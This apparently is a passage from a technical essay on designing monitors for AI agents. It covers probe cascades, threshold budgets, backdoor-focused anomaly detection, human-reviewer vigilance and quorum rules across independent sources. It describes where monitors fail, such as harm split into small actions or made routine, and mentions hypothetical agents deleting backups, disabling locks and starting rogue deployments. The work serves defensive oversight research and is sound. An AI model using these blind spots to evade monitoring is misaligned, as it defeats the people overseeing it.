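| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
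| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms, compared with the 99% assumed above. It missed about 11% of the real dangerous actions that reached it, which is close to the assumed rate. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The miss rate on the synthetic cases, which were all attempts to leak data, was a third as high.

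If the developer in the example sent 0.4% of tasks to reviewers, the reviewers would receive 40,000 a month. Anthropic can accept that rate because a block goes back to the agent, which looks for a safer route, and a person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The monitor has since become the default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* suggests that the monitor leads to fewer harmful actions than asking users to approve each step. The comparison draws on sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged, so it leaves out any harm that the pipeline missed.

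Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used a probe as the first stage of a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran it on live traffic throughout December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first generation refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 sampled conversations. The 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken flags, and it does not measure the share of harmful requests the system caught. Evidence on misses comes from hired attackers, who found one serious vulnerability in some 198,000 attempts.

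In this system, when the probe passes traffic on, the final score is a weighted average of both stages' scores rather than the second stage's alone, so it uses what each detects. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and that averaging the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers.

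A first stage can also settle the clear cases, both positive and negative. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining 8% of cases to a language model. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either part alone, though the margins of error were wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports the same advantage across a range of computing budgets.

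### Setting a threshold from a review budget

The developer can work backwards from how much its staff can read.

1. One reviewer reads about 2,000 records a month. With one reviewer, the monitor may flag 2,000 of the 10 million tasks, or 0.02%.
2. Score a random sample of a million recent tasks, sort the scores, and set the threshold so that only the top 200 exceed it. This step needs no labels, because failures are too rare to affect the result much.
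3. Score a set of known failures and count how many exceed the threshold. If too few do, the developer needs more reviewers, a second stage or a better detector.

Suppose the scores of harmless tasks and of failures follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for a 90% catch rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Different budgets then buy the following:

| False-alarm rate | Flags a month | Reviewers | Failures flagged, of ten |
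|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 50 | 9.8 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 5 | 9.0 |
| 0.02% | 2,000 | 1 | 8.0 |
| 0.002% | 200 | 0.1 | 6.0 |

Hiring 45 more reviewers would catch less than one extra failure a month, so the money is better spent on the detector.

Kramár and colleagues instead set their threshold by assigning penalties, counting a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a percentage point of misses. In the example, one point of false alarms is 100,000 tasks and one point of misses is a tenth of a failure, so the same penalties would count one missed failure the same as 100,000 false alarms. Anyone who sets penalties should convert them into numbers of cases like this before accepting them.

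A low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data to establish. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of independent harmless cases needed to be confident, with error chance δ, that a threshold keeps false alarms below a rate α:

m ≥ log δ / log(1−α)

Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is no more than 5% takes at least 59 harmless cases, and showing that it is no more than 0.02% takes about 15,000. With these minimum samples, the threshold has to be set at the highest score of any harmless case, which may be above the scores of most failures. A larger sample allows a lower threshold for the same limit on false alarms.

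Whether the false-alarm rate is measured per command or per task matters just as much. If a monitor scores every command separately, a task with 50 commands gives it 50 chances to raise a false alarm. At a rate of 0.1% per command, with independent errors, it would flag 4.9% of harmless tasks, or nearly 490,000 a month. To stay at 0.1% per task, it would need a rate of about 0.002% per command.

The harmless cases must also resemble real traffic. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages from agents' records. On 6,282 test records, it caught 93.1% of the passages involving harmful hacking and flagged 5.44% of the harmless records. At the same threshold, it flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, caught 72.7% of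 the harmful passages when calibrated to the same target. That comparison favoured the probe, because the same process labelled both its training data and the test data.

At a stricter setting, none of the three language-model monitors that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged any of the 3,217 coding sessions. With a sample of that size, the false-alarm rate could still be 0.12%, which would mean 12,000 false alarms a month in the example.

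### What average scores hide

A monitor that never flags anything is right on 99.9999% of the example's tasks, so accuracy is useless for judging monitors here. Researchers more often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

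AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including those that raise too many false alarms to be practical. A detector could rank every failure above 99% of harmless tasks but below the other 1%. Its AUROC would be 0.99, yet it would catch no failures until it had flagged all 100,000 harmless tasks in that 1%. With the bell curves used above, a detector needs an AUROC of about 0.999 to catch 90% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.92 would catch about 14% at that rate.

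Gao found an even larger gap in practice, with a small agent that read tool results containing hostile instructions. A probe predicted whether the agent would obey them, with an AUROC of 0.92. But at a threshold fixed in advance to flag 5% of safe cases, it caught none of the 38 unsafe ones, and thresholds meant to flag 10% flagged 19% to 20%. Gao had wanted at least 40 unsafe cases and treats the result as under-supported. On two other datasets, detectors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 caught 64% and 72% of cases at a 5% budget. Even that budget would produce 500,000 flags a month in the example.

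The detector with the highest AUROC can also be the wrong choice when false alarms must be rare. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless single requests. It had a higher AUROC than any of the three language-model monitors, but all three did better at false-alarm rates below 10%. At the strictest setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3, one of the monitors, caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%, a single request. In the example, flagging 2% of tasks would mean 200,000 flags a month.

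### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, proposed a more ambitious kind of anomaly detector in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. His example is a model that predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Normally the cameras show the diamond because it is there, but after a clever theft they show a fake the robber has left. The model predicts the same picture in both cases, but for different reasons. A mechanistic anomaly detector would find an explanation for the model's predictions in normal cases and flag any new prediction that this explanation doesn't cover, even if the input looks ordinary.

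ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" and suggested starting with an easier test, detecting backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model to appear only after a trigger. Researchers have mostly used statistical substitutes for explanations. EleutherAI, a research group, trained models to answer correctly when a question mentioned a name like Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned a name like Bob. The detectors learned from easy Alice questions and had to pick out the Bob cases among harder questions. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports a best average AUROC of 0.87 for detectors that judged cases one at a time and 0.94 for those that could analyse the whole test batch, which in deployment would mean waiting for a batch to accumulate. The *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* found that methods tracing the effects of a model's parts did not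 consistently beat simple scores on activations.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that success depended heavily on the subject and the model. The best detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic. But on questions about city populations and text sentiment, where Llama 3.1 8B had learned both ways of answering, average AUROCs were 0.49 and 0.53, about as good as guessing. Different activation scores also succeeded and failed in the same cases, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, so a developer would gain little by running several.

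A newer method, described in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), did much better on backdoors. It makes many small changes to the model's weights and records how the model's error on each input changes. Errors should rise and fall together on inputs that rely on the same internal mechanisms, so an input is suspect if its error doesn't move with those of a set of trusted examples. On a backdoor that required the model to infer from a biography that the user was a software engineer, the method reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for Mahalanobis distance. However, it needs far more computation per case, and a planted backdoor is an unusually distinct mechanism. Other failures may not involve a distinct mechanism, as when an agent deletes backups using the same reasoning it uses to delete old temporary files, because it is wrong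 about what the folder holds.

### When dangerous behaviour looks normal

Anomaly detectors assume that dangerous behaviour looks unusual, so they can miss it when it is common in the reference data. If an agent routinely deletes large folders without checking for another copy, and this rarely causes harm, the detector will treat such deletions as normal. It will then flag the deletion of a customer's backups only if they are exceptionally large. Anthropic describes overeager actions as looking like reasonable problem-solving, taken further than the user authorised. Cleaning the reference data helps only if somebody recognises the bad habit, and a fixed rule against it would then need fewer resources and be more reliable than an anomaly score.

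Harm can also be spread over many ordinary actions. If the agent deletes the 400 gigabytes in 400 one-gigabyte tasks, every task is smaller than average. A running total for each account would expose the pattern, but it needs its own threshold and raises its own false alarms. Kaakai and Raffi recommend monitoring the recent past and near future as well as the present for this reason, but they had results only for the present.

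The same dilution happens inside one long record. Kramár and colleagues tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe averaged its score over the whole text, and it missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of those buried in very long texts. Another used only the highest-scoring tokens. It missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long texts. The design they selected averaged scores over windows of ten tokens and used the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long texts.

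Changes in normal use can also hide failures. Suppose customers with larger accounts join, and the scores of harmless tasks rise by half a standard deviation while those of failures don't change. In the bell-curve example, false alarms rise from 10,000 to about 48,000 a month. If the developer raises the threshold to get back to 10,000, the catch rate drops from 90% to 78%, and the developer can't see this loss from the monthly count of flags.

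Recalculating "normal" every month has the opposite weakness, because it can miss gradual change. An agent that goes from disabling 20 locks a month to 40 over a year adds only one or two each month, well within chance variation, so a comparison with the previous month never raises an alarm. A developer can keep a fixed reference period alongside the moving one, and retest the detector on known failures whenever anyone changes the threshold or the reference data.

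## Placing human reviewers in the chain

In the running example, human reviewers recognise six of the eight serious failures among about 10,000 flagged records a month. Experiments on people searching for rare things suggest that this assumed rate of 75% may be too high.

A human reviewer can find out things that aren't in the log. If an agent has deleted 400 gigabytes, the reviewer can phone the customer and ask whether they wanted that. A reviewer can also hold powers that a developer would hesitate to give a program, such as suspending the agent for every customer. People also make different mistakes from software. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system with five radiologists on mammograms (breast X-rays). The numbers are small, but seven of the eight cancers it lists as missed by the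 AI were simple masses, whereas eight of the 15 it lists as missed by one or more radiologists appeared in other ways, such as distorted or unusually dense tissue.

### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to assign people, train them and give them a place in its structure. In their hiring example, an AI system scores applicants from recorded video interviews. One module transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, produces a score from 0 to 100. The known weakness is transcription, because poor sound causes errors that can lower the score, especially when English isn't the applicant's first language.

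A hiring manager checks each applicant using a tool that warns of poor sound and high transcription error rates. The manager can ignore the score and judge the applicant unaided. A technician watches for scores that drift apart between groups of applicants, and a compliance officer decides whether reported problems amount to unfairness. Either the technician or the compliance officer can stop the scoring module.

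On paper, the manager has the information, skill and power to intervene. The manager may not have enough time, since Gaube and colleagues list the number of applicants and the short time for checking as risks. The manager's motivation is even more doubtful, because the manager also answers to a group leader for filling jobs quickly, and setting aside a score means more work. The plan also lets each overseer decide when to intervene, so two conscientious managers could treat the same bad transcript differently.

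The reviewers in the running example have similar problems. Each has 2,000 records to review a month, which leaves no time to phone a customer. Gaube and colleagues warn that people are bad at prolonged passive monitoring, and that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. They also warn that an overseer who has responsibility without control can become a scapegoat.

### Searching for what is almost never there

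*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage X-rays. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Professionals show the same effect. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread these over nine months to keep cancer rare, at about 1% of cases instead of the usual 0.3%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, and none reported recognising a planted case. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during ordinary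 work.

Besides the difference in rarity, the second setting was an experiment with no patients waiting. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists more careful in the clinic, but the opposite happened.

People are even more likely to miss rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game whose players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Real failures make up 0.08% of the flagged records in the running example. If the reviewers did as badly as those players, they would recognise about two of the eight failures, and the monitor and reviewers together would catch 22% of all failures instead of 60%. Reading a log differs from searching a picture, so the true loss could be much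 smaller, but a developer can't assume it is zero.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that many misses happen because people get used to answering "nothing here" and answer too fast, and that they would correct themselves if allowed. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, accept this for simple searches but note that in harder ones, people still missed rare targets more often even when they could correct their answers. In many experiments, people also demand stronger evidence before reporting something they rarely see. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to attention drifting from the task.

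### Planting targets to keep reviewers alert

Many obvious remedies have failed. According to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect survived when researchers made people wait before answering, filmed them, or showed them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Incentives may help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, although rarity still had more influence than reward.

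Planted targets have done better. Airports in many countries already use Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain. Airports use the system mainly to train and check staff, so Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

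Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary condition, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. In the other, the students saw 50 extra displays with feedback, either scattered through the task or grouped in the middle. The students found more of the real targets in that condition, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. When they had to look for two different letters, however, the extra displays mainly helped them find the letter that the researchers had planted more often. In the running example, planting dozens of deleted backups might not help a reviewer notice a leaked password.

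Planted targets can also make people more willing to report a target without making them better at judging whether one is present. Chen and Howe compared planted targets with the Australian practice of having two people read each mammogram. Their volunteers searched artificial images, 4% of which contained a target. Either two people searched each image, or one person did and used the time saved to search for planted targets, which raised the overall share of images with a target to 44%. Of the 14 people who searched in pairs, 13 also searched alone. The planted targets increased both hits and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve people's ability to distinguish images with a target from those without. Each experiment had only seven pairs, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed, but Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

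The cost of planting failures depends on the length of the queue. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, the extra scattered displays raised the share of displays with a target to 25%. To reach that share among 10,000 flagged records, the developer would have to plant about 3,300 failures and pay reviewers to read a third more records. If a second automated stage first cut the queue to 108 records, 25 planted failures would be enough.

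### Reading after the monitor

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's conclusion and stop looking for evidence against it. Sossavi and colleagues studied how radiologists read mammograms that a first reader had already marked. Four radiologists reviewed every case from a set of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was an AI system in about half the cases and another radiologist in the rest.

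The second readers dismissed a cancer 13 times out of 316 when the first reader had marked it, and missed it 32 times out of 52 when the first reader had missed it too. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.61 between the two readers' misses, higher than the 0.53 that Scarinci and colleagues measured between copies of one language model with different prompts. Part of the correlation between readers must come from cancers that are hard for anyone to see.

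The radiologists' odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague. But this extra scrutiny mostly removed false alarms. A second reader raised the share of cancers caught from 84.3% to 90.7% when a radiologist had read first, but only from 83.6% to 85.2% when the AI had. The AI's manufacturer took part in the study, and cancer was far more common than in real screening, so readers had more reason than usual to stay alert.

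A reviewer in the running example is in a weaker position than those radiologists, who saw every mammogram, because the monitor's two monthly misses never reach the reviewer. The reviewer can dismiss false alarms, and may wrongly dismiss real failures, but can't add failures the monitor didn't flag, so the review filters the monitor's output further without providing a backup. Reading unflagged records at random wouldn't change this, since a reviewer who read 2,000 a month would come across a serious failure about once in 40 years. To catch what the monitor misses, people need another source of cases, such as customers' complaints or the storage company's list of deletions.

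Two people can review the same flagged record independently as long as neither sees the other's verdict. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of breast screening, first readers of 99,013 mammograms recalled 2,928 women for further tests and found 616 cancers. Second readers, who did not know the first verdict, recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. That is about seven recalls for each extra cancer, compared with about five for each cancer the first readers found.

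Second readers lose some of that independence when they can see the first reader's verdict. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* covers 1.1 million women at 43 English centres, where an arbitration step settled every disagreement. Second readers who could see that the first had recalled a woman were more likely to recall her too, so the case bypassed arbitration. Hiding the first verdict lowered the odds of recall by 8% and raised the share of recalled women who had cancer from 20.6% to 22.1%, but did not clearly change the number of cancers found.

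*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* summarises earlier studies, which found that blinded readers recall more women and detect more cancers. The handling of disagreements may explain the difference. If one vote is enough for a recall, each independent opinion adds recalls, whereas an arbiter can overturn some.

In the running example, suppose two reviewers read each flagged record, each recognises 75% of failures, and either can escalate. Together they recognise 7.5 of the eight failures if their misses are independent, but 6.6 if their misses correlate at 0.61. The second reading takes another 830 hours a month either way, so a developer who adds it should at least keep each reviewer from seeing the other's verdict before deciding.

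### When extra reviewers reduce safety

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could backfire. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his argument at length.

Sagan's first reason is that an added component can bring down the whole system. An extra aircraft engine can keep the plane flying, but it can also catch fire and destroy the others. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures do this. If failures are rare, a plane with two engines then has about 0.8 times the crash risk of a plane with one, and a plane with three has about 1.2 times. An extra guard may likewise be working for the attackers. In AI oversight, each new reviewer who can see customers' records and stop the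 agent adds another account that somebody could steal or misuse.

The second reason is shirking, in which people take less care because they expect others to catch what they miss. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking explains this. One crash can't show that fewer reviewers would have done better, but the two overseers in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example could easily shirk in this way, each leaving a doubtful score for the other to check.

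Sagan's third reason is what he calls overcompensation, where people take bigger risks because they feel protected. Before the Challenger launch in 1986, managers who worried that cold might weaken a rubber seal in a booster rocket took comfort in the backup seal, but the cold disabled both. Similarly, a developer might let its agent switch off locks without asking because reviewers read the flagged records afterwards, even though by then it is too late to restore anyone's backups.

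Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that in Sagan's model each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is worthless. Other assumptions about shirking give very different results. Sagan's guards start at 75%, the same as the reviewers in the running example, so the table applies the models to reviewers who read the same record. It shows the chance that at least one of them recognises a failure if their misses are otherwise independent.

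| Reviewers per record | Each added colleague costs 15 points | Each costs 15% of what is left | Each costs 5% of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second reviewer helps under all three assumptions, but a third adds little or nothing unless shirking is mild. Bunn also notes that colleagues can make people more effective, since guards may run away from a fight they expect to lose.

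*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) reports a computer simulation that supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, and a conference version gives the details. Infiltration by disloyal guards reduced security by itself, while shirking mainly wasted guards and made the infiltration problem worse. This result depends on Ghaffarzadegan's assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, however many guards there are. Overcompensation alone did not make security collapse, but it used up the safety margin. Security recovered when management capacity grew along with the guard force.

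Making one named person answerable for each case can counter shirking, because that person can't assume that somebody else is dealing with it. Regular tests show whether adding a reviewer helped. They can also counter overcompensation, since a developer that knows its chain catches 60% of failures has less excuse for relaxing its other controls. Bunn wants teams independent of the guards to design such tests, because guards are unlikely to admit that they shirk. Tests limit overconfidence only under the conditions they cover, and Challenger's managers had never seen the seals tested in cold like that on launch day. Neither remedy protects against a stolen reviewer account, which calls for tighter limits on access.

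### Organising the review

The evidence supports the following procedures, though most of it comes from images and none from agents' logs.

- Hide the monitor's score and explanation until the reviewer has recorded a verdict, then show them and allow a correction. Keep both verdicts on file. The software has to enforce this, because British screening systems let second readers look up the first opinion, and busy people will.
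- Rotate reviewers between flagged records and other work, and have them judge some cases without any automated help so that they keep the skill. Nobody has established the right length of a shift for this work, but a developer can plot the share of planted failures found against hours worked and schedule breaks before it drops.
- Cap the number of records per person, and set no target for closing them quickly. A cap of 1,000 a month would give each record ten minutes and require ten reviewers instead of five.
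- Plant realistic failures of many kinds, chosen by someone outside the review team. Evans and colleagues gave their planted patients false names and kept the results out of the official records. A planted failure likewise needs a block that stops it from suspending a real customer's agent.
- Name one person who must answer each escalation by a deadline, with a deputy for absences. If that person decides not to act, they should record why.
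- Give staff a way to report odd behaviour that doesn't pass through the monitor or the people who run it. An engineer who notices a strange deletion may have found one of the two failures a month that the monitor never flagged, and the developer can compare such reports with the flags, as OpenAI has done.

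## Assigning records, votes and the power to stop

Once a developer has chosen its evaluators, it has to decide what each one reads, how many must object before an action stops, and who may act on an objection. The last decision becomes harder when the evaluators belong to different organisations.

### What each evaluator reads

Suppose an agent pays a company's bills. A supplier sends an invoice for 100 laptops, and the agent proposes to pay it. Three monitors from three vendors compare the payment with the invoice, find that the amounts match and approve the payment. But the company ordered and received only ten laptops. The invoice doesn't show this, so three monitors that check only the invoice are no better than one at catching this kind of error, and adding more wouldn't help.

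Accountants handle the problem with a three-way match, comparing the purchase order, goods receipt and invoice before paying. The three documents usually come from different people, so one mistaken or dishonest person can't easily change them all. If each monitor reads a different document, the two that read the order and the receipt will object to the bill for 100 laptops.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) applies this principle to AI agents and calls each independent record a source. In the published designs for AI monitoring that Zanolini reviewed, each monitor typically sees everything the agent did, and only one design gives different monitors different sources.

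In the running example, the developer could check a deletion against the agent's log, the storage company's list of locked folders and the customer's own backup schedule. If the developer splits these sources among monitors, one that receives only the list of locked folders has no record of what the customer asked for. The developer can reduce this problem by giving every monitor the customer's request and the proposed command, plus one source of its own. It should leave the agent's explanation out of the shared material, as Anthropic does with its coding monitor.

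Some faults show up in only one source. If a supplier delivers eight of the ten laptops ordered but bills for ten, only the goods receipt shows the shortfall. The monitors reading the order and the invoice will approve the payment, even though both have read their documents correctly. When only one monitor can see a fault, the developer has to give that monitor a veto, whatever rule is used to count the other votes.

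### How many flags stop an action

"Any flag stops the action" and "all must approve" are the same rule, because an action that needs every evaluator's approval can't go ahead if one evaluator flags it. With three evaluators, the choice is whether it takes one, two or three flags to stop an action.

The table applies each rule to the example's 10 million monthly tasks, assuming each evaluator has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In the correlated case, half of each evaluator's misses and half of its false alarms come from causes that affect all three. The correlation between any two evaluators is then 0.44 for misses and 0.5 for false alarms.

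| Rule | Failures stopped, of ten (independent) | Harmless tasks stopped (independent) | Failures stopped, of ten (correlated) | Harmless tasks stopped (correlated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single evaluator | 8.0 | 10,000 | 8.0 | 10,000 |
| One flag of three stops it (all must approve) | 9.9 | 30,000 | 9.0 | 20,000 |
| Two flags stop it (majority) | 9.0 | 30 | 8.7 | 5,000 |
| Three flags stop it (one approval is enough) | 5.1 | fewer than 1 | 6.3 | 5,000 |

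When evaluators are independent, a majority vote stops more failures than a single evaluator and only 30 harmless tasks. When they are correlated, it stops 5,000 harmless tasks, but it still stops more failures and fewer harmless tasks than a single evaluator. Requiring three flags has no advantage in the correlated case, because it stops as many harmless tasks as a majority vote but fewer failures.

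In the correlated case, moving from a majority vote to the one-flag rule stops another 0.3 failures and another 15,000 harmless tasks a month, or about 50,000 harmless tasks for each extra failure stopped. Reviewing all 15,000 at five minutes each would take seven or eight more reviewers. The burden is much lower if the agent can usually find a safer route by itself, as Anthropic's coding agent does after a block.

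The developer can also use different rules for different actions. If 1% of tasks involve something irreversible, such as deleting a locked folder, applying the one-flag rule to just those tasks would stop only about 200 harmless ones a month. A majority vote or a review afterward could cover the rest.

### Listing which evaluators may fail together

A majority vote treats evaluators as interchangeable, even when the developer knows that some of them share a weakness. In distributed computing, where a system runs on many machines at once, designers can account for shared weaknesses by listing every group of machines that might fail together. They use the list to work out which sets of machines are enough to make a decision if they agree. Each such set is called a quorum.

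For evaluators, the rule is to refuse any action whose approvers all belong to one listed group. If the list is right, every action that goes ahead has at least one approver that hasn't failed.

Zanolini illustrates this with nine monitors, in which each of three model families reads each of three sources. Suppose that one family and one source may fail at the same time. If those are family A and the invoice, the monitors look like this:

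| | Order | Receipt | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Family B | Works | Works | Fails |
| Family C | Works | Works | Fails |

Five of the nine monitors have failed. If they approve a bad payment, it passes by five votes to four. If they object to a good one, it gets only four approvals. To get both cases right, a rule that counts votes would have to refuse five approvals in the first and accept four in the second. Zanolini proves that giving the monitors different weights doesn't help. A rule based on the list gets both cases right. It refuses the five approvals because one family and one source together account for all of them. It accepts the other four because no single family and source together account for them all.

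The simplest version has one monitor per source and assumes that at most one source is wrong. Approval from two of three sources is then enough. Two sources would be too few, because if they disagreed, no rule could identify the wrong one.

Monitors that wrongly approve together may differ from those that wrongly object together, so Zanolini lists the groups for each kind of error separately. A rule that never approves a bad action or blocks a good one is possible only if every pair of groups, one from each list, leaves out at least one monitor.

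Zanolini tested twelve small monitors on payment approvals, with four model families reading each of three sources. On new data, requiring approval from at least two sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. Even 0.9% of the tasks in the example would be 90,000 a month, so a developer would want to use such a rule only for irreversible actions.

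Zanolini had also predicted, wrongly, that some rule over the twelve language models would withstand every attack in the test. Adding a thirteenth monitor, a fixed check that compares fields, made such a rule possible again. The results cover only actions that a monitor can check against independent records. They also assume that the request is honest, because a properly documented payment that nobody should have requested passes every check.

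To check whether two entries match, it is better to add a fixed rule than another model. A few lines of code can compare the number of laptops billed with the number received, or look up whether a folder was locked when the task began. But deciding whether a request to free up space covers a particular folder requires a model or a person.

### Dividing the work among organisations

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) reported testing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface, and said both companies had relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The Claude models were generally good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones. They resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.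 They refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests for made-up facts.

In Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, though none seemed seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Most of these findings matched problems OpenAI was already working on. Some of Anthropic's scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing, were new to OpenAI, which is the clearest benefit of having an outsider design the tests.

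The exchange had limits that a deployed system would make worse. Some of OpenAI's prompts came from people attacking particular earlier models, so those prompts could miss weaknesses specific to Claude. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out. The tests covered the models' behaviour in artificial situations and did not show how well either company's monitors would catch a deleted backup.

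The international network of government AI institutes has published three joint tests since 2024. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, in which nine members tested AI agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore ran two models as agents and two others as judges. The other institutes translated tasks and labelled the results in their own languages, on sheets that left out the judges' verdicts.

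On average, the two agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks, though some failures were technical. The judges are more relevant here because they do a monitor's job. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human labels on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the human labelers, so the second judge may catch little that the first lets through.

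Joint testing can also show whether a result depends on the tester's setup. In the part on hacking, led by the UK, three institutes ran the same two sets of challenges and varied one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference to the results, but the choice of challenges made a large one. A developer comparing two evaluators' reports should therefore first check whether they used the same tasks.

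There were fewer independent evaluations than the number of participating institutes suggests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reviewed the published record of all three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models and built the analysis tools. France, South Korea, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, which Singapore ran using its own scoring method.

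The judge models disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya, which labelled the Kiswahili results, did not control the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues can't show that this division of work caused the errors, or that Kenya and Canada wanted a different role. But for the main results on fraud and leaks, the nine members' work was closer to one evaluation with many expert readers than to nine evaluations.

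Shared incident reports let a developer learn from failures elsewhere. If a competitor reports that its agent switched off a lock, the developer in the example can plant the same failure among its own tasks and see whether the monitor flags it. METR's 2026 pilot with four developers similarly pooled information, on risks as well as incidents. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one for the industry. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them very hard to stop. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which probably made it easier for them to share but means customers cannot tell whose agents are riskier.

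As a further step, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes an agreement that obliges organisations whose agents interact to test them together in a shared environment and share their results with one another. In the example, joint testing could show the developer and the storage company whether the agent can switch off a lock before it does so in a customer's account.

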